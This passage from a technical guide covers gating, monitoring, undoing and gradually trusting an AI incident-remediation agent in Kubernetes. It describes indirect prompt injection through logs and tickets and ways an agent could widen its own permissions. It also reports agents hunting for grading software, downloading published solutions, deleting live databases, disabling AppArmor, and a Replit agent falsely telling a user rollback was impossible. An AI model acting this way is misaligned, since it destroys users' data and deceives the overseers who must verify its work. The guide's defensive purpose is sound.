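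He and Yu ran these tests on one workstation with an imitation target, so the results show that the counting works but not that a whole cloud system is safe. When they deliberately made the policy too permissive, the system authorised a harmful change. Single-use permissions also don't prevent conflicts between approved actions. Suppose a service has three machines and needs two. Two agents could each get permission to empty a different machine, leaving only one. The shop therefore needs a shared limit for each service as well as single-use permissions.

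### A small policy for terminate and revert

The following pseudocode combines the shop's earlier entries for a hung web replica and for a compromised web image.

A gate outside the model receives each proposed action along with its service, target and approval. It refuses the action if the stop switch is on, if the cluster state, counters or log can't be reached, or if the service is not "web-tier".

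    if action is "terminate":
        refuse unless target has failed its health check for 2 minutes
        refuse unless the other 3 replicas are healthy
        refuse if a security alert is open on target
        reserve 1 termination (limit: 1 in 10 minutes, 3 in a day)
        log the decision, then evict target

    else if action is "revert":
        refuse unless target is a digest that passes all five image tests
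        refuse unless the archive holds evidence from the suspect replica
        refuse unless approval is for this service and this digest,
            is under 30 minutes old, and is unused
        reserve 1 revert (limit: 1 in a day) and mark approval as used
        log the decision, then set the digest in the repository

    else: refuse
```

The agent supplies only the four values in the first line, and the gate looks up everything else. If a reservation would exceed its limit, the gate refuses. It logs every refusal and alerts a person. The rollout settings, which replace one replica at a time, are in a file that the agent can't change.

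Suppose that at 14:00 the agent asks to terminate replica 3. The gate finds that the replica has been failing its health check since 13:57, that the other three are healthy, and that no security alert is open. The last termination was yesterday, so the gate reserves a termination, logs the decision and requests the eviction. Kubernetes then checks the request against the role, the admission policy and the disruption budget, and evicts the Pod.

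Later that day, an intruder gets into the web tier, and an engineer approves a revert to version 50. The agent then reads a support ticket whose author claims that version 50 loses orders and that version 48 is safe. The agent requests a revert to version 48 and attaches the approval for version 50. Version 48 passes the image tests and the evidence is in the archive, but the gate rejects the request because the approval is for a different digest. The rejected request doesn't use up the approval or the one revert allowed that day. If the ticket is right, the engineer can approve version 48.

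### Hostile text and altered telemetry

A language model doesn't reliably separate instructions from the data it reads, so someone can redirect an agent by placing instructions in a ticket, a log or a runbook. This is called indirect prompt injection. An agent investigating a break-in can't avoid this risk, because it has to read logs that the intruder may have written. The intruder may also alter telemetry, the measurements and alerts that describe the system's condition, and then even an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will reach the wrong conclusion.

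Podala Narasimha describes an example in which a log line contains an instruction to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. If the agent follows it, the gate blocks the request because the policy forbids zero replicas. If the gate is misconfigured, the admission policy should block the request for the same reason, provided that it covers the account making the request. The repeated blocks then alert the security team. Podala Narasimha did not test this example experimentally and reports no measurements of how often such attacks succeed.

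| Layer | If hostile text steers the agent | If someone alters the telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity permissions and roles | Still hold | Still hold |
| Admission policy | Still holds | Still holds |
| Rate limits | Still hold | Still hold |
| Conditions on health and alerts | Hold if the gate looks up the facts itself | Fail if the gate reads the altered source |
| Human approval | Weaker, because the agent's summary may mislead | Weaker, because the evidence may be false |

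An intruder might make a replica fail its health check while avoiding the security sensor. The agent would then ask to terminate the replica, and the gate would allow it because every condition holds. The eviction would destroy the intruder's traces, except for logs already copied to an outside server. The rate limit caps the loss at three replicas a day, but the first one may contain the important evidence. The shop could also require a checkpoint before every termination, which would delay some harmless restarts by a minute or two.

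Bilal and colleagues recommend sorting sources by how far the agent may rely on them. Approved policies and settings are authoritative, runbooks and tickets are advisory, and chat logs and text from outside the company are untrusted. Under the shop's policy, a ticket could prompt the agent to investigate version 50 but could never satisfy a condition for replacing it.

A team can also split the agent in two. In Podala Narasimha's design, one agent reads the raw logs but has no permission to change anything. It passes a structured summary to a second agent, which plans the repair and never sees the logs. The first agent can still produce a false summary, so the split reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The descriptions that tell a model how to use its tools also need protection, because a compromised supplier could add instructions to them. The gate can store a fingerprint of each description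 when a person approves the tool, and block the tool if the description changes.

To limit leaks, Podala Narasimha allows the agent to contact only the gate, the language model, and the service that looks up network names. Under these rules, the PocketOS agent couldn't have reached Railway's API directly, even with the token. The model's provider still receives everything the agent reads, so the tools should remove passwords and customer data from their output before the agent reads it.

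### What the agent may never change

Every agent needs an exclusion list of things it may not change even with approval. For the shop's agent, the list should include:

- its own permissions, and any account or role that could widen them
- the approval rules, the gate, its counters and the stop switch
- security logs, alerts and the settings that control them
- backups, and how long the company keeps them
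- disruption budgets, and the list of approved images

The team should enforce this list with identity permissions and organisation-wide denials as well as the gate, so that one mistake can't remove the limits. It also has to look for indirect ways around them. If the gate's rules are in the same repository as the image versions, a change that looks like a revert could also raise a limit, so the rules should be in a separate repository that the agent can't write to. Podala Narasimha describes a similar risk in Kubernetes, where an agent might widen its cloud permissions by editing its account's annotations, which are notes that can link the account to a cloud role. The platform team should therefore control that link.

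Backups should be in a different account from the data, with a delay before anyone can permanently delete them. Crane asks for separate storage and for every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Both are sensible, but the delay also protects the backups if a person confirms the wrong deletion.

### The stop switch, emergency access and a failed gate

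A stop switch should disable the agent in a single step. Podala Narasimha's version withdraws the agent's identity, ends its sessions at the gate, blocks its network traffic and shuts down its program. Since the agent can act only through the gate, the first two measures should be enough to stop new requests, but credentials the gate has already issued may continue to work. In the *Sovereign Execution Broker* prototype, He and Yu let staff cancel all outstanding permissions by raising a shared number, which each copy of the broker checks every five seconds. An AWS credential issued just before the cancellation could still be valid almost 15 minutes later. The switch should therefore also add a deny rule for the account that carries out changes, and the team should rehearse and time its use.

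Stopping the agent doesn't cancel changes the cloud has already accepted. If the agent is stopped after replacing two of four web replicas, someone has to decide whether to finish the rollout or reverse it. Turning the agent off should leave existing isolation rules in place, because removing them could reconnect an intruder. Any engineer on call should be able to turn the agent off, but two people should have to agree to turn it back on.

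A circuit breaker can stop the agent automatically. Podala Narasimha suggests triggering it after several failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals by the gate, or a change that doesn't improve the original symptom. This would catch failures that don't involve an attacker, such as an agent that keeps restarting a service when the fault is in the database behind it.

Staff also need emergency accounts that bypass the gate. He and Yu keep these accounts outside the agent's path, with their own sign-in, permissions and records. The organisation-wide denial has to exempt the emergency accounts, or it will lock staff out along with the agent. The agent must not be able to read the credentials, so they can't be in a file on a machine it uses. Each use should alert a second person, because an intruder would want these accounts too.

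If the gate is down, the agent should change nothing. He and Yu's prototype, for example, refuses requests once it has been unable to check for cancelled permissions for five seconds. This is the right default, but it gives an attacker a reason to disable the gate first. The shop could keep a small script that uses no language model, has its own account and cap, and can isolate one web replica at a time. During a gate failure, a person would run the script and handle everything else through emergency access.

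A gate failure must not block other people and programs. If an admission check covers every change to the cluster and refuses changes whenever it can't reach the gate, Kubernetes may be unable to replace crashed Pods. The shop should apply that check only to the accounts that carry out the agent's changes. It should then switch the gate off in the test environment and confirm that the agent can't change anything and that Kubernetes still replaces a failed Pod.

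## Checking the result and undoing the agent's change

A change can meet all the gate's conditions and still fail to fix the problem, or make it worse, so software has to measure the result and undo the change if necessary. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a remediation agent for Kubernetes built around this step. The researchers tested it on reliability faults such as wrong settings, with no attackers.

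### The no-regression rule

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read, the mitigation agent makes changes, and the undo agent reverses them. Each attempt at a repair is a transaction with four steps:

1. The system records the current state.
2. The mitigation agent runs at most $K$ commands, with $K$ set to 20.
3. The system measures how severe the problem is now.
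4. If the service hasn't crashed and severity is no higher than at the start, the change stays. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues call this transactional no-regression. They define the severity of a state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service-level agreements (promises such as a maximum response time), and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, which represents lost capacity. A total outage has infinite severity. The weights only have to be positive, so a team has to choose them. With illustrative weights of 1, 3 and 5, a system with two alerts, one broken agreement and one lost machine has a severity of $2 + 3 + 5 = 10$.

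In one of the paper's examples, severity is 15 when the agent decides to replace a service's image. The agent scales the service to zero replicas, changes the image and starts three replicas, but the new image is bad. Severity rises to 24 during these steps and ends at 30. Because this is higher than the starting value, the undo agent restores the old image, and severity returns to 15. With a good image, the same steps raise severity from 15 to 22 and then lower it to 11, so the change stays.

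The rule compares only the starting and ending values. The paper treats the values in between as hidden, but they are hidden only from the other agents. Customers still can't use the service while it has no replicas. The shop's policy against zero replicas would block this plan.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its initial value $b$ at any moment when no transaction is in progress. They make three assumptions:

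- One writer: only one agent can change the system at a time.
- Exact undo: undoing a transaction restores the recorded state completely.
- Bounded length: no transaction has more than $K$ commands.

The proof is by induction. Severity starts at $b$, and reading the system doesn't change it. A committed transaction ends with severity no higher than when it began, and undoing a transaction restores the state before it. Severity is therefore at most $b$ after every step.

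This argument doesn't rely on the limit of 20 commands, which is meant to keep the risky period short. But a single command that waits for a slow database can take an hour. The limit also came from measuring how often the agent succeeded. With GPT-4o, success rose from zero at three steps to about 54% at ten, and performance levelled off after 15. A team that wants to limit harm should add a time limit and allow far fewer commands.

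The proof also assumes that only the agent's changes can make the system worse. If a fault spreads while the agent is reading logs, severity can rise above $b$ and the agent has no change to undo.

### The stack of recorded actions

STRATUS saves each change and the affected object's earlier state on a stack, so that it can undo the newest change first. If the agent raises a memory limit from 10 to 20 gigabytes and then to 40, undoing the newest change first returns the limit to 20 and then to 10. Undoing the oldest change first would leave it at 20. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy because the undo agent only has to restore an object's old description, and the controllers then change the running system to match.

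STRATUS refuses actions that it can't undo, such as deleting a whole namespace, and replaces others with versions that it can undo, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Where possible, it also tries a command as a dry run, in which Kubernetes processes the request without applying it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that changes to application data and effects outside the cluster are difficult to undo perfectly.

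In one published run, the databases of a hotel-booking application couldn't start because their six storage classes, the settings that tell Kubernetes how to create disks, were missing. The mitigation agent created one with the wrong type of disk, and the databases still didn't start. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the disk type of an existing storage class, so leaving the faulty one in place would have blocked the correct one. The undo agent deleted it, and the mitigation agent created all six correctly on its second attempt.

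In that run, STRATUS undid the first attempt because the service was still failing. Undoing it for that reason is stricter than the formal rule, which lets a useless change stay as long as severity doesn't rise.

### What undo adds to the success rate

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, all much weaker than current models. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 69.2% of the AIOpsLab problems, compared with 46.2% for the next best agent. On ITBench it solved 50%, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. They then removed parts of the GPT-4o version.

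| Version | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt. Undo also cut the average time per problem from about 20 minutes to under 14. On ITBench, undo did not change the number of problems solved. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected Pods cleared the alerts, so the agent could pass without making any repair that would need undoing.

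A later comparison suggests that undo matters less with a stronger model. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) ran STRATUS and the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS got the top score, fixing 78.5% of the faults to Claude Code's 75.6%, and the researchers credit undo and retry for this. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS dropped to 61.1%, while Claude Code fixed 76.3%. The two agents differ in many other ways, and the comparison did not include STRATUS without undo, so it can't show how much undo contributed. Undo can't make up for a weak model, since STRATUS fixed only 40.4% with Kimi K2.5.

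Undo is still useful in production, where a failed attempt left in place can harm customers even if the next attempt succeeds. But the agent shouldn't make many attempts just because it can undo them. STRATUS allows up to nine retries, and with GPT-4o it used five or more in over 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. Each failed revert of the shop's web tier would change the code for every customer and destroy more evidence, so the agent should escalate after the first failure.

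### What the severity score misses in an attack

The same score can reward the wrong response to an intruder. Suppose one of the shop's four web replicas raises a security alert, and each lost replica counts as lost capacity. With the weights above, severity is 1. If the agent isolates the replica, the alert remains and the shop loses a replica, so severity is $1 + 5 = 6$ until a replacement is ready. If the system measures severity before then, it undoes the isolation and reconnects the intruder. If the agent terminates the replica instead, the alert clears, a replacement starts and severity falls to zero. The system keeps that change, although the replacement has the same vulnerability and the termination destroyed the evidence.

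A vulnerable image that nobody has attacked yet raises no alert in this system, so it adds nothing to severity, and patching it can't improve the score. If the patched image is slow enough to break one service-level agreement, severity rises from 0 to 3 and the undo agent restores the vulnerable image. An attacker could cause this by flooding the shop with requests while the system is checking the patch.

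Some actions that STRATUS allows also cannot be undone exactly. Its example stack includes a deleted Pod, which Kubernetes can recreate, but without the contents of its memory. If the agent has replaced a malicious image, an exact undo would reinstall the malware, because the recorded state contains it.

Adding an "open hole" term to the formula wouldn't solve the problem, because a sum lets an improvement in one place hide damage in another. If the hole counted for 4 points, a change that reopened it but recovered one replica would lower severity by 1 and stay. The shop should therefore keep the service score and the security checks separate:

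| Service after the change | Security checks | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No worse | Pass | Keep the change and continue watching |
| No worse | Fail | Keep any isolation or firewall rule in place and escalate |
| Worse | Pass | Ask a person, because undoing the change may reopen the hole |
| Worse | Fail | Undo the change unless the earlier state contains malware, then escalate |

The canary stage of a patch can be an exception to the third row. While three vulnerable replicas are still serving customers, reverting the fourth to the old image adds little risk, so the rollout software can do it without approval. Once all four run the patched image, a person should decide whether to revert.

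### Other writers

STRATUS uses a lock to make its own agents take turns, but engineers, attackers and autoscalers (programs that add replicas when traffic rises) can make changes without it. Chen and colleagues list this lack of support for simultaneous writers as a limitation. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a lock that several agents share, but an intruder can ignore that lock too.

Restoring a recorded state can erase what these other writers have done. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this on small text files. An agent edited a file, someone else edited it later, and the software tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later work in all eight cases. Restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since preserved the later work in all eight, but left the agent's edit in place. A merge removed only the agent's edit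 in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs, and stopped without changing anything in the other four.

The files were artificial and nobody wrote to them during the undo, but the same problem can easily occur in a cluster. If an engineer adds web replicas for a sale after the agent has changed the image, restoring the whole earlier description removes those replicas, just as reverting drift would. The undo agent should restore only the image field, and only if that field still holds the value the agent gave it. Kubernetes can catch last-minute changes by rejecting a write if the description has changed since the writer last read it. If the write fails for this reason, the gate should recheck what changed before retrying.

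### Security checks after a fix

STRATUS uses three checks to decide whether it has finished: the original alert has cleared, test requests succeed, and all components are healthy. In one problem, every Pod looked healthy but 115 of 117 test requests failed because a container was running the wrong program. All three checks concern reliability, so a security team has to add its own checks for each action.

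| Action | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|
| Patch | Every replica runs the new image; a rescan no longer finds the flaw; a test attack fails |
| Isolate | The suspect replica can't send or receive traffic, and its old connections have closed; a replacement is serving customers |
| Terminate | The container has really stopped on its host; no replacement has raised the same alert |
| Revert | Every replica runs the requested digest; a test attack fails; stolen credentials no longer work; no unapproved accounts or network rules remain |

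As with patches that the agent writes, the team should first confirm that the test attack works against the old image, then run it on a sealed copy with the same image and settings as production. If there is a firewall rule, the team should run the attack both through the firewall and directly against the program. If the attack fails only at the firewall, the program is still vulnerable and the shop depends on that rule.

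Fixing the vulnerability doesn't remove an intruder who has already moved to another workload. The agent can search the logs of other services for the program, network address or stolen account that the intruder used. The intruder may also have disabled the security sensor, in which case the lack of alerts would look like a successful fix. The agent should therefore trigger a harmless test event and check that the sensor raises an alert.

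A program outside the agent should run these checks and record the results, because the agent may be wrong about why a service recovered. Clark and colleagues report that in SREGym's runs without disturbances, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 fixed the fault in 62% of the cases where its first diagnosis was wrong. This is useful when the goal is to restore service, but after an attack, a service that recovers for unknown reasons may still have the vulnerability the attacker used.

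### How long to watch

A check that runs too early can reject a good fix. In the hotel-booking run, several Pods were still crashing when the agent finished its second, correct attempt. STRATUS had waited only 15 seconds in the first attempt, but this time it waited 300 seconds before the final check, and by then every test request succeeded. A team should measure how long each service normally takes to recover and wait at least that long, unless the change is clearly making things worse.

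To catch a fix that only seems to work, the team has to keep watching for longer. Suppose an automated attack has been setting off the same alert every 20 minutes on average, at random times. If the fix did nothing, the chance of seeing no alert for $t$ minutes would be

$$P(\text{no alert}) = e^{-t/20}$$

After 20 quiet minutes, that chance is still 37%. After an hour it is 5%, so an hour without alerts is fairly good evidence. If the alert had come only every eight hours, the same confidence would take a full day. The calculation doesn't work for a human attacker, who can notice the fix and wait a week, so the team also needs the test attack.

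A reasonable starting schedule for the shop is to check service health and image digests after five minutes, look for returning alerts for at least an hour, and keep watching for a full day to cover the nightly jobs. For the next week, the team can rescan daily and look for attempts to use the old credentials. The agent shouldn't close the case before that week ends, and the shop should keep the evidence and undo records until then.

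The agent's permission to undo its change should end much sooner, perhaps after 30 minutes. By the next day, engineers may have made changes that depend on the new version, and customers may have saved data in its format. Reverting is then a new change that needs its own conditions and approval.

### When undo fails

An agent that has lost track of the system's state may do more damage by trying to repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked. It then "moved" each file to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the change, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

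An agent can also wrongly report that a change cannot be undone. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried it anyway and got his data back. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should depend on systems outside the agent, such as a log of every operation, old versions of data and backups that nobody can overwrite.

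STRATUS partly follows this advice, because its undo agent works through the stack mechanically. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which actions to undo. That might avoid reversing useful changes, but a misled model could choose wrongly both when it acts and when it decides what to undo. The mechanical version is therefore safer for security work.

The gate should save the undo plan before it makes a change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, describes rollback as the rarest capability in such systems and says it depends on what the system records when it acts. *POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS because people can audit its rollback only after it has run. If the approval request includes the undo plan, the approver can see beforehand, for example, that undoing a patch will bring back a known flaw.

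The gate can test the plan against Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for restoring a state exactly. The system must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever performs the undo must already have the right to write that state back. Nobody outside must have seen the changed state or acted on it. An agent that opens a port for ten minutes may fail the last requirement, because closing the port doesn't retrieve data that an attacker copied while it was open.

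After an undo, the gate should compare the live system with the record. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the documented way to undo a change in the version-control program Git restored all the files but lost the information about an unfinished merge. Checking only the files would have missed this. *Cordon* (2026) undoes agents' changes to files and then counts the differences that remain.

If the comparison finds a difference, or a step of the undo fails, the shop could follow this procedure:

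1. The gate repeats the failed step once, with the same recorded value. As with the typed revert action, each step must therefore give the same result if it runs twice.
2. If the step fails again, the gate stops accepting changes from the agent for that service. Isolation and firewall rules stay in place.
3. The gate sends a person the list of steps that succeeded, failed or haven't run, with the recorded and current values.
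4. The person chooses another route, such as replacing the workload from a known-good image. If customer data is wrong, the database team decides whether to restore a backup.
5. Before the agent resumes, it discards its old picture of the system and reads the current state again.

Sometimes the best response to a mistake is to leave the change in place. Suppose the agent isolates a web replica because of a false alarm, and the controller has already started a replacement. If the undo agent restores the old labels, the controller counts five replicas and deletes one, possibly one that is serving customers. It is simpler to keep the replacement and have a person terminate the isolated replica.

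## Testing the agent and widening its authority

An undo procedure limits the damage from one mistake, but it doesn't show how often the agent makes mistakes. A team can find that out in four stages. The agent works first on records of past incidents, then on injected faults in a test environment, then on live incidents where it can only propose actions. Finally, the team lets it perform one narrow type of action in production. Each type of action needs its own pass through the stages, because handling hung replicas well is little evidence that the agent will revert changes correctly.

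### Four stages for one action

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar progression for agents that repair Microsoft Azure's network. It has five levels, from an agent that only advises to one that refines its own procedures. Promotion depends on five metrics, including the success rate and how often people override the agent, but Malik doesn't publish the thresholds. The table below uses example numbers for the online shop's simplest action, evicting one hung web replica.

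| Stage | Entry condition | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 30 past cases with an agreed right answer, including false alarms and attacks | An acceptable proposal in at least 27 cases; escalation in every attack case |
| Test environment | Replay passed; the gate, the undo procedure and the stop switch all work | 60 clean runs across at least ten different faults; no eviction in any staged attack |
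| Live, propose only | Tests passed with the same model, instructions and tools; the agent has no right to change production | 60 proposals with no failure found afterwards; reviewers catch most planted bad proposals |
| One action in production | The action has an entry with a maximum and conditions; someone is on call | None; the shop widens the entry or withdraws it |

Replaying past incidents takes few resources, and it can include real attacks. The agent should see only the records that existed at the time, not the report written afterwards. Unpublished incidents are best, because the model may have been trained on public ones. But a recording can't show the effects of a repair, so replay tests the agent's judgement only up to its first change.

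In a test environment, the agent can carry out its repair and see what happens. The faults have to be real defects. Clark and colleagues point out that many fault-injection tools only kill Pods or drop packets, which leaves the agent nothing to repair except the tool itself. Their benchmark, SREGym, plants defects such as a wrong network port.

The shop should add its own security cases, such as a harmless program that behaves like an intruder's, or a log line containing instructions. It should also test what happens when two programs try to make conflicting changes. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent trying to delete a virtual machine while another tries to delete and recreate it. If the second agent acts before the first, the first agent's deletion fails, and that agent keeps retrying and destroys the replacement.

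In the propose-only stage, people carry out the proposals they accept, and the follow-up checks show whether each was right. A rejected proposal counts as a failure unless the reviewer turns out to be wrong. The stage lasts for a number of cases rather than a period of time, such as Microsoft's two to four weeks.

### What the benchmarks measure

SREGym has 90 problems in live Kubernetes applications. The agent submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades with nine yes-or-no questions. The agent then repairs the system, and software checks that the fault is gone and the service is healthy. In runs without added disturbances, the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, got both the diagnosis and the repair right 60.7% of the time.

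The older benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench supplied 34 of the problems. Another 13 involve kinds of failure those two lack, such as failing disks and self-sustaining overloads. The table gives the share of runs in which both the diagnosis and the repair were right.

| Agent | 34 older problems | 13 new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
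| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

In one of the new problems, a disk returned occasional read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither suggested examining the disk. When Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, all the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. An intruder could exploit this tendency with a decoy fault.

AIOpsLab and ITBench are also easier because, according to Clark and colleagues, they run their fault-injecting programs as visible Pods, which an agent can find and switch off without repairing anything. A good score on either is therefore weak evidence for giving an agent more authority.

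Newer models do better on a different set of tasks. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at each of 12 jobs, such as recovering a damaged database or setting up a storage cluster. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score, 89.2%, but completed only 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly, and Claude Opus 5 completed 26.

Across all the agents, 91.5% of checks on the immediate repair passed, compared with 80.9% of checks on whether the repair survived a restart or a reapplied configuration, and 38.9% of checks on whether the agent had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from just two tasks. The restart result matters for security because a firewall rule that disappears on restart reopens the hole without anyone noticing.

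SREGym scores the system's final state, so an agent could break a healthy service, restore it and still get full marks. Cai and colleagues did count the healthy services that each fix degraded. Some of InfraBench's checks fail if the agent has lost data or cut off a neighbouring machine, and a language model reviewed the logged commands afterwards.

That review flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. In 22 of them the agent was looking for the grading software, and one agent downloaded the published solution twice. In the other, more harmful cases, agents deleted live database copies, wiped a machine to force it back into its cluster, and switched off AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs may do, when only one of its profiles was in the way. Logs existed for only 515 of the 648 scheduled runs, and Gao and colleagues warn that an agent without a flag may still be unsafe.

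Looking at a system can also damage it. In the database task, opening the database before copying its log of recent changes could erase the pages needed for the repair. 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. After a break-in, the same mistake would destroy evidence, so an agent at the "observe" level should examine a copy of any suspect data.

Neither SREGym's faults nor InfraBench's tasks include an attacker, so their scores don't measure how an agent behaves when someone has forged the logs it reads.

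### What operators report

The evidence from production comes mostly from the companies that built the agents. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, catalogues 1,794 studies, including 88 on agents that help run cloud systems. The closer review covers four that report production use. One of these agents assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the cause by 25.8%. Most of the published figures for the four cover diagnosis and response speed, but a team needs to know more than that before it lets an agent make changes.

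The exception is DualLane, whose operators reported 7.1% "agent-induced errors" after more than a year, but Balasubramanian doesn't say what this is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the plans the agent executed, about one plan in 14 went wrong, which would be far too many for reverting a payment service. It could instead be the agent's share of all recorded errors, in which case readers could infer almost nothing from it about how often the agent fails.

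Balasubramanian found no independent replication of any of these results and no common benchmark connecting them. One person compiled the catalogue, a language model applied the selection rules, and the appraisal relied on abstracts, so it could easily have missed a replication. Its overall findings are still consistent with the audits by Zhao and colleagues and by Bilal and colleagues.

Malik's paper makes the strongest claims. It reports that the Azure network agents resolve over 90% of incidents with well-understood causes and that fewer than 5% of cases involve a false remediation. It also reports "zero critical incidents" in a heading, but the sentence below claims only that no potentially harmful action reached production "without appropriate verification".

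The text doesn't say how many incidents or actions there were, define a critical incident, or give dates beyond "multiple months". Its false remediation figure covers only actions taken when none was needed, so it leaves out wrong repairs of real faults. Malik also works for the team that runs the system. The claims may well be true, but zero critical incidents in 100,000 actions would justify much more trust than zero in 100, and a reader can't tell which is closer to the actual record.

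### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent has a true failure rate $p$ and its cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound. A single failure raises it considerably.

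| Cases | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

After 40 approved proposals without a failure, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 14, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 proposals without a failure.

The calculation also holds only if somebody notices every failure. If the only check is the reviewer, and reviewers catch 60% of bad proposals, then 40 proposals without a rejection put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 12%. The failure count therefore has to come from the follow-up checks.

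If ten web replicas hang each month, the shop needs six months to collect 60 cases and two and a half years to collect 300. A wrong eviction causes only a few failed page loads, so a 5% bound is probably good enough for evictions. But at one revert a month, collecting 60 cases takes five years, so a small shop can't justify automatic reverts from its own production record. A company with hundreds of services could collect the cases much faster, provided the services really are similar.

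The test environment is quicker, since 300 runs at ten minutes each take 50 hours. But those runs bound the failure rate only for the faults that the shop thought to inject.

### Easy cases and hard ones

A clean record is evidence about future cases only if they resemble the past ones. Suppose 290 of the 300 clean runs involved replicas that hung after a network fault, and the other ten involved memory leaks. The bound is 1% for the mixture but 26% for memory leaks, because only ten runs tested them. If leaks become common after a new release, the 1% bound no longer applies.

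Repeating the same test doesn't help much. In InfraBench, Fable 5 was perfect in all 24 attempts at eight of the tasks, but in only four of 12 attempts at the other four tasks. Running the eight easy tasks another hundred times would have produced an impressive record without showing how the agent handles the other four. The shop should therefore count clean runs separately for each kind of fault, and let the agent act alone only on the kinds with enough clean runs.

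The calculation is invalid for attacks, because attackers choose the cases. An agent that fails on 1% of random faults may fail every time on one particular trick, and an intruder who finds that trick can repeat it. So no number of clean runs justifies removing the caps or the gate's conditions.

### Measures to keep

Six measures cover most of what the shop needs to watch once the agent is working. Software outside the agent should record them for each action.

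| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| False remediation | Incidents with at least one false remediation |
| Undo rate | Actions that software or a person later reversed |
| Refused requests | Proposals that the gate rejected, with the reason |
| Recurrence | Fixed cases in which the same alert returned within a week |
| Time exposed | Time from detection until the test attack fails, including any wait for approval |
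| Approvals overturned | Proposals that reviewers rejected or changed, and approvals that later proved wrong |

Malik's five promotion metrics overlap with this list but don't include recurrence or time exposed. Both matter more for a compromised workload than for a network fault. A router that works again is usually fixed, but a web replica can work perfectly with an intruder still inside it.

Some of these numbers can improve for bad reasons. The undo rate falls to zero if the check that triggers an undo stops running. An agent can also lower its false remediation rate by escalating every difficult case, so the shop should record the share of cases escalated as well. A rise in refused requests may mean the agent has misunderstood the rules or that somebody is feeding it hostile text. The recorded reasons help tell these apart.

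A team cares how many incidents went wrong, so it should count by incident rather than by command. InfraBench's 27 flagged commands are 0.16% of all the commands, but they came from 16 of the 515 logged runs, or about 3%.

### Promotion and demotion

To widen the agent's authority, a person changes one field of one entry at a time. For the hung web replica, they might raise the maximum from three evictions a day to six, or add a second service with the same design. If the agent then does worse, the team knows which change to reverse.

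Demotion should be automatic and quick, because a mistaken demotion only means that people approve a few more requests. Malik describes circuit breakers of this kind. One lowers the agent's level for a single category of incident after too many failures, and another can return the whole system to giving advice. The shop could start with these triggers:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Two false remediations in the last 50 uses of an action | That action needs approval |
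| Any attempt to change something on the exclusion list | The agent can only observe until somebody has investigated |
| A new model, new instructions or new tools | Every action goes back to "propose" and the tests start again |
| A major change to a service | Actions on that service need approval |
| A measure stops reporting | The actions it covers need approval |

With the first trigger, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time has a 97% chance of demotion within its first 50 uses. For an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is about 9%.

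A new model should trigger retesting because, although new models are usually better overall, they can be worse at particular tasks. In InfraBench, Claude Opus 5 scored higher overall than Opus 4.8 but averaged 0.47 out of 1 on setting up a storage cluster, a task the older model completed perfectly in all three attempts. Tools also affect performance. In a Kubernetes test that Balasubramanian cites, access to tools raised the agents' average repair rate from 10.9% to 61.1%.

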